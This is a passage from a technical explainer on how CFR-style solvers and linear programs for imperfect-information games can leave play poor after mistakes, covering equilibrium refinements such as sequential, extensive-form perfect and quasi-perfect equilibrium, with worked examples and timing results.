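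Regret matching gives rejected actions a probability of exactly zero, but the problem can also occur under rules that don't. Hedge, another rule that CFR can use, avoids exact zeros by giving each action a weight that grows exponentially with its past payoffs. If the opponent in the original entry game uses Hedge with a step size of 0.1, its odds of entering fall by at least 9.5% in every iteration. Its probabilities of entering add up to less than 10.6 over an endless run, so the solver's side gets the equivalent of at most about ten visits to learn from.

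### The order of updates decides the result

Many implementations of CFR update the players in turn. If the solver's side updates first in the entry game, it gets the same regrets as before and stays at U. If the opponent updates first, it switches to Out before the solver's side updates. The regrets for U and D are then zero in every iteration, so the solver's side stays at its initial 50/50 mix.

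An even mixture guarantees 1.5 after In, while always playing U guarantees 1. Both strategies have zero exploitability, so a programmer who chose the order for convenience would have no reason to notice the difference.

Letting the opponent update first isn't better in general. In the smallest game from Farina and Sandholm, the opponent can end the game and win 1 chip, or play on and let the solver's side choose between winning 0 and 5 chips. With simultaneous updates, the solver's side settles on 5 after one iteration. If the opponent updates first, it immediately switches to ending the game, and the solver's side never learns to prefer 5. It keeps choosing each option half the time, so it wins an average of 2.5 chips instead of 5 when a real opponent plays on.

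### What CFR+ changes

*Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues) describes CFR+, the variant behind the 2015 solution of limit hold'em. CFR+ resets negative regrets to zero after every iteration. It updates the players in turn and weights iteration t by t in the average, so later strategies count for more.

The reset helps when an abandoned action becomes good again. After 100 iterations of ordinary CFR in the entry game, In has a regret of −100, and the opponent would not enter again until that regret had risen above zero. Under CFR+ its regret is zero, so the opponent would enter in the next iteration if entering had become the better action. In a large game, opponents therefore return sooner to situations where the solver's side plays badly enough for them to gain.

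It makes no difference where entering is never worthwhile. In the entry game, the solver's side still ends up at U or at 50/50, depending on who updates first. The new weights don't fix the opponent's average strategy after In either, because t multiplied by a reach probability of zero is still zero.

CFR+ lowers exploitability much faster than CFR, but it doesn't necessarily converge faster to an equilibrium that plays well at unreachable information sets. In Burch's Leduc experiments, the exploitability of the average strategy fell roughly in proportion to T^−0.72 under CFR and T^−1.33 under CFR+.

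Cepheus, the limit hold'em solution, avoids the frozen average. Burch reports that it plays the current strategy from the end of the run instead. At information sets that a player's own earlier choices rule out, the current strategy reflects all the regrets CFR kept collecting there. The change doesn't help at information sets that the opponent avoids, since CFR collects no regrets there. The theorem's guarantee also covers only the average, so the team had to measure the exploitability of the strategy it released.

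### Sampling

For the largest games, even one pass through the whole tree takes too long, so Monte Carlo CFR explores a random part of the tree in each iteration. According to *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games*, variants of Monte Carlo CFR computed the blueprints for Libratus and for Pluribus, a program for six-player poker.

A common version, external sampling, tries every action of one player but samples a single action for the opponent and for chance. Dividing each sampled regret by the probability of the sample makes the updates correct on average. But a situation the opponent rarely allows gets a few large, noisy updates instead of many small ones, and a situation with an opponent factor of zero still gets none.

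In the entry game, this makes the final strategy depend on the random seed. Suppose the solver's side updates first, with one sample per player in each iteration. With probability 1/2, the sampled opponent stays Out and the solver's side remains at 50/50. With probability 1/4, the opponent enters and plays L, which moves the solver's side to U, and with probability 1/4 it enters and plays R, which moves the solver's side to D. The opponent then updates and switches permanently to Out, because entering loses against either reply. The solver's side therefore keeps the strategy it reached in that first update.

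Zinkevich and colleagues sampled only the cards in their original experiments on limit hold'em. After 200 million iterations, CFR had visited each of the 1.65 trillion game states in their abstraction fewer than 2.5 times on average, yet exploitability inside the abstraction was already below 13 thousandths of a small bet per hand. Each information set combines many states, so it had about 22,000 visits, but a visit has no effect on the regrets if the opponent's current strategy never reaches that point. Sampling the cards is therefore much less of a concern here than sampling the opponent's actions.

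### Pruning

Burch suggests that a program can save time by skipping regret updates wherever the opponent's factor is zero and updates to the average wherever the player's own factor is zero. This leaves the result unchanged, because the skipped updates would have added nothing.

Regret-based pruning also skips updates that would have improved play. After 100 iterations in the entry game, the regret for In is −100. Payoffs in this game differ by at most 4, so the regret can rise by at most 4 per iteration, and the opponent can't return to In for at least 25 iterations. Until then, a program can ignore everything after In without affecting play at the first decision. But ordinary CFR would have improved the opponent's choice between L and R during those iterations. With pruning, both the opponent's current strategy there and its average go out of date.

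*Reduced Space and Faster Convergence in Imperfect-Information Games via Regret-Based Pruning* (2016) uses counterfactual best responses, which could fill this kind of gap. An ordinary best response only has to do well at the information sets it reaches. A counterfactual best response maximises counterfactual value at all of the player's information sets, including those that its own earlier actions rule out. In the game with losses of 1 and 100, it would choose to lose 1. It still cannot guide play where the opponent's factor is zero, because every action there has a counterfactual value of zero.

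### Neural networks

*Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2019) replaced CFR's table of regrets with a neural network. Deep CFR collects training examples by external sampling and fits a new network in every iteration. The network takes the cards and the betting so far as input, and estimates how much better or worse each action is than current play. It therefore produces estimates for every information set, even one that Deep CFR has never visited.

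At an abandoned information set, a table keeps its old strategy, while a network estimates one from situations that look similar. Steinberger (2019), in *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, describes this as an advantage, because the network may play sensibly in states it has never seen. Sensible play seems likely when a hand is strong enough to be played the same way after almost any betting. It seems less likely when an unusual raise changes which cards the opponent probably holds, since the network has few examples of such raises to learn from.

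Deep CFR partly removes the reach weight. On average, a training example's value equals the regret divided by the opponent's and chance's factors, so it is no smaller in rare situations than in common ones. But rare situations still supply fewer examples, so the network fits them less closely. Brown and colleagues' main test game, a shortened form of limit hold'em, has over a billion information sets, while the network has 98,948 parameters and each player's memory holds 40 million examples.

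Brown and colleagues proved that the average regret of Deep CFR eventually stays within a bound that depends on the network's prediction error. They measure this error on the examples in memory, so it doesn't measure how well the network predicts at information sets with no examples. Their theorem, like the original one, bounds regret for the whole game.

When no action at an information set has positive regret, CFR's theory allows any choice. Deep CFR picks the action with the highest estimated regret. In the paper's experiments, restoring the usual uniform choice made the final exploitability about 50% higher. Suppose tabular CFR used Deep CFR's rule in the entry game, with the opponent updating first. U and D would be tied at zero, so the solver's side would always play whichever one the program used to break ties, and its guarantee after In would drop from 1.5 to 1.

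In Deep CFR, a second network learns the average strategy, which introduces additional error. Steinberger compared this network's output with an average computed directly from the stored networks of all the iterations. In a poker game with two betting rounds, the player followed the directly computed average while the opponent moved at random. The difference in action probabilities, summed over the actions, averaged 0.012 at the first decision and 0.175 after five player actions. Part of the cause is that a finite number of samples can miss an information set. If one pass has a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching it, 10,000 passes, the number Brown and colleagues typically used per iteration, will all miss it about 90% of the time.

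### Linear programming has the same freedom

None of this is peculiar to self-play. Koller and Pfeffer described the fault in their solver ten years before CFR appeared, when the usual way to solve such games was linear programming. A linear program maximises a quantity subject to a list of linear constraints. For the entry game, let p be the probability of U, g the amount the solver's side can guarantee after In, and v its guarantee for the whole game. The program maximises v subject to

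v ≤ 0 (the opponent can stay Out),

v ≤ g (the opponent can go In),

g ≤ 4p + (1 − p) (the opponent can play L),

g ≤ p + 2(1 − p) (the opponent can play R),

with p between 0 and 1. The largest possible v is 0, and every value of p achieves it. The program has no reason to raise g above 0, because a higher g doesn't raise v.

The value of p therefore depends on which algorithm solves the linear program. The optimal solutions fill a pentagon when plotted with p on one axis and g on the other. The simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, returns a corner of this pentagon. Two of the five corners have p = 0, two have p = 1, and only one has p = 1/4, the value that guarantees 1.75. An interior-point method, which approaches the solution from inside the region the constraints allow, can return other values of p.

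Linear programming can find an exact equilibrium, whereas CFR only approaches one, but Farina and colleagues point out that linear programming doesn't scale to large games. Exactness doesn't help here anyway, because every point in the pentagon is an exact equilibrium. To get p = 1/4 reliably, the program would need a further instruction, such as to maximize g once v has reached its maximum.

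## Which stricter definitions of equilibrium require good play everywhere?

It is easy to write an extra instruction for a single decision, as in the entry game, but nobody could write one for each information set in a game with trillions of them. Game theorists have instead proposed general rules, called refinements, that accept some Nash equilibria and reject others. A strategy that passes is still part of a Nash equilibrium, so in a zero-sum game, playing better after mistakes doesn't lower the payoff it guarantees.

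### Subgame perfection

Subgame perfection requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, as well as in the game as a whole. A subgame in this strict sense consists of a single position and everything that can follow it, and it must contain the whole of every information set it touches. (Poker researchers use the word more loosely, for a part of the game in which the private cards are still unknown.)

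This rule excludes the poor play in both small games from earlier. In the game where the opponent can win 1 by ending it at once, a subgame begins if the opponent plays on, and in that subgame's only equilibrium the solver's side takes 5 instead of 0. In the entry game, everything after In is a subgame, and in its only equilibrium the solver's side plays U with probability 1/4.

The rule stops working when a player cannot tell which mistake the opponent has made. Farina and Sandholm show this with a game in which the opponent can end play and win 1, or continue by choosing b or c. The solver's side then chooses l or r without knowing which one the opponent chose, and receives the following amounts.

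| Solver's side | After b | After c |
|---|---|---|
| l | 0 | 1 |
| r | 5 | 5 |

Choosing r is better in both cases. But the positions after b and c share an information set, so neither starts a subgame. The opponent does best by ending the game even against l, so l is part of a Nash equilibrium. That equilibrium is also subgame perfect, because the only subgame is the whole game.

Because the cards in Kuhn poker are hidden, no single deal starts a subgame, so every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect. The same is true of Guess-the-Ace, where the opponent may offer $1,000 for guessing whether the top card is the ace of spades. Miltersen and Sørensen found that Gambit still returned the bad guess when they set it to solve subgames separately.

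### Undominated equilibrium

One strategy weakly dominates another if it does at least as well against every opponent strategy and better against at least one. An undominated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy. This requirement rules out l in Farina and Sandholm's example, because r dominates it. It also rules out guessing the ace of spades.

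It doesn't help in the entry game. Playing U more often earns the solver's side more against L and less against R, so no mixture of U and D dominates another, and always playing U passes the test.

A strategy can also pass the test by doing well against a very strange opponent. Miltersen and Sørensen change Guess-the-Ace so that, after the guess, the opponent may hand over another $1,000 for no reason. Against an opponent who does this only after hearing "ace of spades", that guess earns about $1,019 on average and the sensible one about $981. The bad guess is the best reply to that opponent, so nothing dominates it. Farina, Gatti and Sandholm observe in *Practical exact algorithm for trembling-hand equilibrium refinements in games* that few poker strategies are dominated, since the opponent often has a later chance to make a mistake.

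### Sequential equilibrium

David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced sequential equilibrium in 1982. It requires a player to have a belief at every information set, reached or not, and to act on it. Etessami (2014), in *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium*, sets out the formal definition. A belief system μ gives each position h in an information set a probability μ(h), and these add up to 1 within the set. The strategies σ and the beliefs μ together form a sequential equilibrium if they meet two conditions:

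- **Sequential rationality.** At every information set I, the player's strategy from there onward earns the highest possible average payoff, with each position h in I weighted by μ(h).
- **Consistency.** There is a sequence of strategies that converges to σ, in which every action always has positive probability, and the beliefs that Bayes' rule derives from those strategies converge to μ.

The second condition, consistency, restricts beliefs at information sets that play never reaches, where Bayes' rule would divide by zero. When every action has positive probability, play reaches every information set with positive probability, and the belief in history h at information set I is π(h)/π(I). A belief is consistent if it is the limit of these beliefs for some sequence of such strategies that approaches the equilibrium as the probability of mistakes goes to zero.

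In Guess-the-Ace, the chance of the ace is 1 in 52 under every pattern of mistakes, so the guesser must give the sensible answer. This remains true with the second $1,000 in the game, because sequential rationality also applies to the opponent, who would not hand the money over. In the entry game, the solver's belief about L must match the opponent's strategy, and each player must reply optimally to the other after In. Only the pair of strategies in which U and L each have probability 1/4 satisfies both conditions.

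Consistency is much less restrictive when the opponent knows something that the solver's side doesn't. Suppose the opponent looks at the top card before deciding whether to make the offer. If it offers by mistake with probability ε when the card is the ace of spades, and with probability ε² when it isn't, Bayes' rule gives the ace a probability of

(ε/52) / (ε/52 + 51ε²/52) = 1/(1 + 51ε).

The probability that the card is the ace of spades approaches 1 as ε shrinks, so guessing "ace of spades" is sequentially rational. If both mistakes are equally likely, the probability stays at 1/52 and the other guess is better, so sequential equilibrium allows either guess.

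Sequential equilibrium also doesn't account for mistakes that the opponent has yet to make. Miltersen and Sørensen demonstrate this with a version of Kuhn poker that uses an ace, a king and a queen, and lets a player who faces a bet raise by one more chip. Gambit's strategy for the first player passes with the ace and, if the opponent then bets, calls instead of raising, even though the ace is the best hand. A sensible opponent, including the computed one, would fold to a raise, so raising earns no more than calling, and the strategy is part of a sequential equilibrium. Against a person who sometimes calls raises, the strategy wins one chip less each time that person would have called. Raising weakly dominates calling, so the first player must raise in any undominated equilibrium.

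Therefore, neither refinement implies the other. An undominated equilibrium can prescribe poor play after a mistake has already happened, as in the entry game, while a sequential equilibrium can include strategies that don't account for possible future mistakes.

### Extensive-form perfect equilibrium

In 1975, Reinhard Selten proposed a way to cover both kinds of mistake. It replaces beliefs with trembles, which are small forced probabilities of playing each action. For a small ε > 0, the perturbed game Γ(ε) has the same tree and payoffs as the original, but both players must choose every action at every information set with probability at least ε. An extensive-form perfect equilibrium (EFPE) is any limit of Nash equilibria of Γ(ε) as ε goes to zero. Selten's original definition lets the minimum differ from action to action, as long as all the minimums go to zero.

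The entry game shows how this works. Let x be the probability that the opponent goes In, q the probability that it then plays L, and p the probability of U. The average payoff to the solver's side is

x × (4pq + p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q + 2(1 − p)(1 − q)) = x × (2 − p − q + 4pq).

The bracket is always at least 1, so the opponent loses by entering and sets x to its minimum, ε. In the original game, x would be zero and p would not affect the payoff. With this minimum, the payoff changes at a rate of ε(4q − 1) as p rises and ε(4p − 1) as q rises.

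If q were above 1/4, the solver's side would play U as often as the rules allow. L would then give the opponent a lower payoff than R, so the opponent would reduce q to its minimum, which is below 1/4. If q were below 1/4, the solver's side would play U as rarely as possible, and the opponent would want to raise q. The only equilibrium is p = q = 1/4. This holds for every ε below 1/4, so it is also the limit.

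When ε is 0.01, playing U with probability 1/4 guarantees the solver's side an average of 0.0175 in the perturbed game, while playing U as often as possible guarantees only 0.0104. Without trembles, both strategies guarantee exactly 0. The trembles make the guaranteed value at the root depend on the quality of play after In.

They also make the first player raise with the ace, because the opponent now calls the raise with at least a small probability. Etessami credits Selten with proving that every finite game with perfect recall has an EFPE, and Kreps and Wilson with proving that every EFPE is a sequential equilibrium.

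### Quasi-perfect equilibrium

A player in Γ(ε) must also account for its own trembles at later decisions. Eric van Damme removed this requirement in 1984 with quasi-perfect equilibrium (QPE), in which a player accounts for the opponent's past and future mistakes but assumes that it will make none itself from now on.

To state this precisely, let V(I, a) be the most that a player can earn on average from information set I onward if it takes action a now and then plays as well as possible. The opponent's strategy, with all its mistakes, stays fixed. A player's strategy σ is an ε-quasi-perfect best reply if it gives every action positive probability and, for any two actions a and b at any I,

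V(I, a) < V(I, b) implies σ(I, a) ≤ ε.

A pair of strategies is ε-quasi-perfect if each is such a reply to the other. A QPE is a limit of such pairs as ε goes to zero. Roger Myerson found a definition of EFPE that differs from this one only in replacing V(I, a) with what the player earns by taking a and then following its own trembling strategy.

In a QPE, a player does not have to plan around its own future mistakes, but it must still play well after mistakes it has already made. Hillas describes the player as ignoring its own mistakes except where they lead to one of its information sets. In the earlier game with losses of 1 and 100, a player following a QPE chooses to lose 1 rather than 100 after continuing by accident.

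Van Damme's definition doesn't lead directly to a perturbed game that a program could solve. Miltersen and Sørensen supplied one in 2007. They set a minimum weight for each sequence of a player's own actions instead of a minimum probability for each single action. A sequence's weight is the product of the player's probabilities for the actions in it, and a sequence of k actions must have a weight of at least ε^k. Any limit of equilibria under these bounds as ε approaches 0 is a QPE.

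Their proof considers an equilibrium under the bounds and a continuation from I that uses only actions with probability above ε. Every sequence along this continuation has a weight above its bound, because a weight of at least ε^k multiplied by a probability above ε is more than ε^(k+1). The player could therefore shift a little weight from this continuation to any other without breaking a bound. If the other continuation had a higher payoff, the shift would raise the player's payoff, which is impossible in equilibrium. Every such continuation must therefore be optimal, as van Damme's definition requires.

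In the entry game, the weight of In must be at least ε, and the weights of In followed by L and In followed by R must each be at least ε². The opponent gives In exactly ε and can then choose any q from ε to 1 − ε, so the solution is again p = q = 1/4. Miltersen and Sørensen stress that the limit must be of action probabilities, not of weights. Here the weights of In and of In followed by L are ε and ε/4. Both go to zero, so their limits don't determine the probability of L after In, but that probability is the ratio of the weights, which is 1/4 for every ε.

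The bounds ε^k lead to some of a game's QPEs but may miss others. Farina and Sandholm report that Gatti and colleagues later showed more general bounds, using other polynomials in ε, can produce all of the game's QPEs.

### Why the same bound on every sequence fails

Requiring a weight of at least ε for every sequence, however long, brings back the original fault in the entry game, although the rule looks simpler and still forces play into every part of the game. In followed by L and In followed by R must each have a weight of at least ε. Both lose for the opponent, so it gives each the minimum and plays L half the time after In. The best reply to that mixture is U. In the limit, the solver's side always plays U and the opponent still mixes L and R equally after In, which is the same pair of strategies that CFR's averages approach with simultaneous updates.

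Farina and Sandholm warn against this bound with a game in which both players see every move. The opponent can end the game at once and win 2. If it plays on, the solver's side chooses between s, which gives both players 0, and r, which lets the opponent choose between winning 1 and losing 2. The opponent would then choose to win 1, so the solver's side should play s.

Under the uniform bound, the opponent must give a weight of at least ε both to playing on and then winning 1, and to playing on and then losing 2. It does better by ending the game, so it gives each of these only the minimum weight. If it plays on, it is therefore equally likely to win 1 or lose 2, and r gives the solver's side an average payoff of 0.5. In the limit, the solver's side plays r, and a real opponent who plays on will win 1, whereas s would have conceded nothing. This limit is not even subgame perfect.

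The bounds ε^k avoid the problem because each additional action multiplies the minimum by ε. A player who has entered a part of the game by mistake can therefore still put nearly all of the weight there on the best action. If the bound were the same throughout, the minimums for later actions could use up all the weight that arrives.

### Should a player allow for its own future mistakes?

EFPE and QPE give the same answer in the entry game, but they can differ when a player has more than one decision. Miltersen and Sørensen's example has a single player, who can finish with 0 at once or go on to a second choice between 0 and −1. In an EFPE the player finishes at once, because it might make a mistake at the second choice. In a QPE the player assumes it will pick 0 at the second choice, so the two routes are equally good and any mixture of them is allowed.

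The caution of EFPE can keep a player from profiting from an opponent's mistakes in a zero-sum game. Suppose the solver's side can stop for 0 or continue. If it continues, the opponent pays it either 0 or 1, and the solver's side then either keeps its winnings or throws away 3 chips. Continuing and then keeping the winnings weakly dominates stopping, because it never earns less and earns more if the opponent pays 1 by mistake.

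If every action trembles with probability ε, continuing gains the player ε from the opponent's trembles and loses 3ε from the player's own. In the EFPE with equal trembles, the player therefore stops, even though stopping is dominated. In a QPE, the player considers only the opponent's trembles and continues. The player could also continue in an EFPE if their own trembles were set to be less than a third as likely as the opponent's, so the EFPE choice in this bonus game depends on the sizes of the trembles.

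In *Two examples of strategic equilibrium*, Jean-François Mertens (1995) describes a game in which no choice of sizes helps. Its two players, here called Ann and Ben, have a common interest, so the game is not zero-sum. One of them has to perform an easy task, and both receive 1 if it is done correctly and 0 if not. They choose who does it by secret ballot. If both name the same person, that person does it. If each names themselves, a coin toss decides, and the person chosen isn't told about the toss. If each names the other, an outsider who cannot fail does it.

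Let a be the probability that Ann botches the task if she has to do it, and b the same for Ben. Both players then earn the following on average.

| | Ben votes for Ben | Ben votes for Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Ann votes for Ann | 1 − (a + b)/2 | 1 − a |
| Ann votes for Ben | 1 − b | 1 |

In a QPE, Ann trusts herself, so she sets a to zero, but she allows for some positive b. If Ben votes for her, she earns 1 whichever way she votes. If Ben votes for himself, she earns 1 − b/2 by voting for herself and 1 − b by voting for him. She should therefore vote for herself, and by the same reasoning so should Ben. Each player's dominant strategy is to vote for themselves and then do the task correctly.

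In an EFPE, both a and b are positive, and both players use the same two numbers. If a is at least as large as b, Ann does no better by voting for herself when Ben votes for himself, and strictly worse when Ben votes for her, so she votes for Ben. Likewise, if b is at least as large as a, Ben votes for Ann. At least one of these conditions must hold, so in every EFPE at least one player votes for the other, which is a weakly dominated strategy. If a and b are equal, both players vote this way.

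Mertens concluded that quasi-perfect equilibrium (QPE) is far superior to the original concept, perfect equilibrium, and found it ironic that the better concept is the one called "quasi". Farina and Sandholm describe the preference for QPE as a consensus in the literature.

Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, agree with the criticism of EFPE but also criticize QPE. They use a one-player game like Miltersen and Sørensen's, in which the player can take the top payoff now or go on to a second choice, where it could still get that payoff or miss it. QPE allows the player to go on. Blume and Meier ask why anyone would take that risk if mistakes are possible at all. Van Damme, who had used the same example, saw nothing odd in going on.

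Under their compromise, each player allows for its own future mistakes but treats them as infinitely less likely than the other players' mistakes. Formally, the player's own trembles shrink to zero first, while the others' stay fixed, and then the others' shrink. This selects the safe route in the one-player game and continuing in the bonus game. In Mertens's game, Ann and Ben each vote for themselves, each believing the other is more likely to make a mistake. An equilibrium that satisfies the compromise always exists, and every such equilibrium is a QPE.

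QPE assumes that players will not make mistakes in their own later moves, which is nearly true of a program that makes its own moves. With EFPE, such a program gives up winnings to guard against errors it almost never makes. EFPE is easier to justify when tired or careless people carry out the strategy. Even then, using a single ε for both players assumes that they are equally careless, and that assumption would need to be checked.

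### Which definitions imply which

Every EFPE and every QPE is a sequential equilibrium, every sequential equilibrium is subgame perfect, and every subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. In two-player games, every QPE is also undominated. Etessami notes that no other implication holds among these definitions in general. In particular, neither EFPE nor QPE implies the other. Mertens's game has no equilibrium that is both, so a stricter definition that implied both would have no solution in that game.

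The next table shows which definitions require good play in four of the zero-sum examples. "Yes" means that the solver's side plays well in every equilibrium of that kind. The EFPE row assumes equal trembles.

| Definition | Entry game | Guess-the-Ace | Raising with the ace | Bonus game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | No | No | No | No |
| Subgame perfect | Yes | No | No | No |
| Undominated | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
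| Sequential | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EFPE | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| QPE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last three definitions disagree only when payoffs are exactly tied. Pimienta and Shen (2010), in *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, discuss an example of van Damme's in which a player can either make a choice or leave the same choice to a partner who receives the same payoffs. In some EFPEs, the player leaves it to the partner, even though keeping it weakly dominates doing so. Slightly raising or lowering the best payoff from keeping the choice would break the tie, and all the definitions would then agree on who should make it. Pimienta and Shen prove that sequential equilibrium, EFPE and QPE coincide for all payoffs outside a negligible set, building on a result by Blume and Zame for EFPE.

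This theorem is of little use for poker. Poker payoffs are whole numbers of chips, and many different hands end with the same number won or lost, so ties are common. Zero-sum games are also a negligible share of all two-player games, because their payoffs have to cancel exactly, so the theorem would still be true if every zero-sum game were an exception.

### One-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium

If a program doesn't slip, it may seem unnecessary to make it tremble at all. Farina and Sandholm therefore propose a one-sided QPE, in which only the opponent trembles. The opponent's strategy must be an ε-quasi-perfect best reply to the program's, while the program's only has to be an ordinary best reply to the opponent's. A one-sided QPE is a limit of such pairs as ε goes to zero. In a zero-sum game, one can find such a pair by solving

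max_x min_y u(x, y), where every sequence of k actions in y has a weight of at least ε^k,

with no lower bounds on the program's strategy x.

Farina and Sandholm prove that every two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall has a one-sided QPE, and that every one-sided QPE is a Nash equilibrium. They chose this form mainly because it is easier to compute than an ordinary QPE. In the entry game, the opponent's trembles alone fix U at 1/4, and a one-sided QPE also plays well in the other three games in the table. The program's strategy is always a best reply to an opponent who plays every action with positive probability, so it is never weakly dominated.

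A one-sided QPE does not protect the program against its own slips. In the game with losses of 1 and 100, the player faces no trembling opponent and doesn't tremble itself, so under a one-sided QPE it can choose to lose 100 after continuing. For the same reason, as Farina and Sandholm acknowledge, a one-sided QPE does not satisfy the usual, two-sided form of sequential rationality.

In games that aren't zero-sum, leaving out one player's trembles can lower the program's payoff even if the program never makes a mistake. Suppose the program is the first player in the earlier example of a non-credible threat. If it plans to end the game and never trembles into playing on, the other player's decision doesn't affect the payoffs, so a one-sided QPE can leave the threat in place and have the program end the game. An ordinary QPE or EFPE makes the program play on with a small probability. The other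 player must then choose the outcome that is better for both, so the program plays on deliberately.

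## How are strategies that play well everywhere computed?

An EFPE or a QPE is the limit of solutions to games with trembles of size ε, as ε shrinks to zero. A program can't solve infinitely many such games, so exact methods solve the game at one small ε and then prove what the limit must be. Faster methods based on self-play usually keep ε fixed at a small value, which works well in some games and badly in others.

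### Trembles in a linear program

The linear program for the entry game in an earlier section is a small case of the sequence-form linear program, the standard exact method for games with hidden information. The unknowns in a sequence-form program are the weights of the solver's own action sequences, plus one value for each of the opponent's information sets. In the entry game, they are p, the probability of U; v, the value for the opponent's choice between Out and In; and g, the value for its choice between L and R. The number of sequences grows in proportion to the size of the game, while the number of complete plans grows exponentially.

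Write x for the weights and w for the values. The program maximises f·w subject to Fᵀw ≤ Aᵀx, where A holds the payoff for each pair of sequences. F and f express the rule that the opponent's weights after a decision add up to the weight before it. For a one-sided QPE, where only the opponent trembles, every opponent sequence of k actions needs a weight of at least ε^k. Call these minimum weights ℓ(ε). The opponent can only choose where to put the weight that is left over, so Farina and Sandholm show that the objective becomes

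(Aℓ(ε))·x + (f − Fℓ(ε))·w,

while the constraints stay exactly as they were.

In the entry game, Out and In must each get a weight of at least ε, which leaves 1 − 2ε for the opponent to place freely. At least ε arrives at the choice between L and R. Each of those actions must get ε², so ε − 2ε² of it is free. The program therefore maximises

(1 − 2ε)v + (ε − 2ε²)g + ε²(3 + 2p)

subject to the old constraints v ≤ 0, v ≤ g, g ≤ 1 + 3p and g ≤ 2 − p. The last term is the payoff from the forced plays of L and R.

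When ε is zero, the objective contains only v, so raising g doesn't improve it. A small positive ε gives g a small positive coefficient, so the best solution keeps v at its maximum of 0 and makes g as large as possible, which gives g = 1.75 and p = 1/4. The entry game needed an extra instruction to maximise g once v had reached its maximum. The trembles have a similar effect for every opponent information set in the game at once.

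### Why the position of ε matters

In 2018, Farina and colleagues defined a "trembling linear program" as a linear program whose coefficients and constants are polynomials in ε. EFPE and QPE also have such programs, but ε appears in different places.

For a QPE, the solver's own sequences also have minimum weights. In the entry game, p must lie between ε and 1 − ε, so both the objective and the limits in the constraints depend on ε.

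For an EFPE, the minimum applies to each action's probability, so the weight of In followed by L must be at least ε times the weight of In. The weight of In is itself unknown, so ε ends up multiplying unknowns. On the opponent's side of the entry game, the constraints become

v ≤ εg,

v ≤ (1 − ε)g,

g ≤ (1 − ε)(1 + 3p) + ε(2 − p),

g ≤ ε(1 + 3p) + (1 − ε)(2 − p).

| Definition | ε in the constraint coefficients | ε in the constraint limits | ε in the objective |
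|---|---|---|---|
| EFPE | Yes | No | No |
| QPE | No | Yes | Yes |
| One-sided QPE | No | No | Yes |

The simplex method moves between corners of the region that the constraints allow, finding each one by solving a system of equations built from the constraint coefficients. For EFPE, ε is among those coefficients. As ε shrinks, some of the equations can become nearly redundant, and tiny rounding errors then cause large errors in the solution, which makes EFPE the hardest of these equilibria to compute. For QPE, the coefficients stay fixed but the region still changes with ε, so a corner that is valid at one ε may lie outside the region at a smaller one.

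With one-sided QPE, shrinking ε changes the ranking of the region's corners but not the region itself. Each time ε shrinks, the simplex method can restart from the last corner it found, without first searching for a valid starting point.

All three programs have a more basic problem with numerical precision. If ε is one in a million, a situation that requires three opponent mistakes has a weight of about 10⁻¹⁸. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so adding this weight to a number near 1 leaves that number unchanged.

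### Testing whether ε is small enough

Suppose a program solves the one-sided version of the entry game with ε = 0.3. The objective is 0.57 at the corner where p = 1 and g = 1, and 0.525 at the corner where p = 1/4 and g = 1.75, so the program would return "always play U", which is the wrong answer. With trembles this large, the opponent must play L at least 30% of the time after In, and U is the right choice against that much L.

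The 2018 algorithm detects this. It takes the corner that the simplex method returned and asks whether it would remain optimal as ε goes to zero. In the example, sliding from p = 1 towards p = 1/4 along the edge g = 2 − p changes the objective at a rate of

ε − 4ε²

for each unit by which p falls. At ε = 0.3 this is −0.06, so moving away from p = 1 makes things worse. But for very small ε, the sign of a polynomial is the sign of its lowest-order term, which is +ε here. Moving away would eventually be an improvement, so the corner is not stable. The algorithm halves ε to 0.15 and solves again. It now gets p = 1/4, where the rates along the two edges that change p are −ε + 4ε² and −3ε + 4ε². Both have negative lowest-order terms, and the other ways of leaving the corner also lower the objective. The algorithm therefore stops with the exact limit.

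In a large game, the algorithm must check thousands of such expressions and whether the corner stays inside the region. For QPE and one-sided QPE, the rates are polynomials, as in the example. For EFPE, they are ratios of polynomials, so the algorithm expands each one as a power series around ε = 0 and computes terms until it finds one that isn't zero. It factorises the matrix of coefficients once and reuses the factorisation for every further term. If that matrix can't be inverted at ε = 0, the algorithm first takes out a power of ε and works with a series that includes negative powers.

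Farina and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends. Every trembling linear program has a positive threshold below which any optimal corner is stable, and repeated halving reaches that threshold in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the game.

Earlier methods for EFPE and QPE used a value of ε that a formula guarantees to be safe. The formula has to cover the worst possible game, so it gives tiny values, such as about 10⁻⁵⁸⁸³ for QPE in Leduc poker with five ranks of cards. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic can't represent that number, and exact fractions with thousands of digits are slow to work with. The 2018 algorithm found a stable corner in the same game at ε = 1/2560.

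### Running times

On five-rank Leduc, the 2018 algorithm found a QPE in about 7 seconds, compared with almost 28 minutes for the formula. Miltersen and Sørensen's earlier version of the simplex method, which carries polynomials in ε through the whole calculation, didn't finish within six hours. On nine-rank Leduc, with 32,724 leaves, computing an ordinary Nash equilibrium took 4.9 seconds, a QPE 52 seconds and an EFPE about 23 minutes.

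Farina and Sandholm reimplemented the algorithm in 2021. They started at ε = 10⁻⁶, divided it by 1,000 whenever the corner failed the test, and replaced exact fractions with 1,000-digit numbers, which was much faster. They computed each player's strategy separately, so the table gives separate times for the first and second player.

| Game | Leaves | One-sided QPE | QPE | EFPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
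| Leduc poker, 5 ranks | 5,500 | 0.2 s / 0.4 s | 0.9 s / 0.6 s | 1.7 s / 1.1 s |
| Leduc poker, 13 ranks | 98,956 | 8 s / 17 s | 43 s / 39 s | 1 min 36 s / 1 min 42 s |
| Liar's dice | 147,420 | 27 s / 28 s | 2 min 18 s / 2 min | 11 min 2 s / 10 min 25 s |
| River endgame | 21,599,932 | 19 min 36 s / 10 min 14 s | failed / 11 min 52 s | failed / failed |

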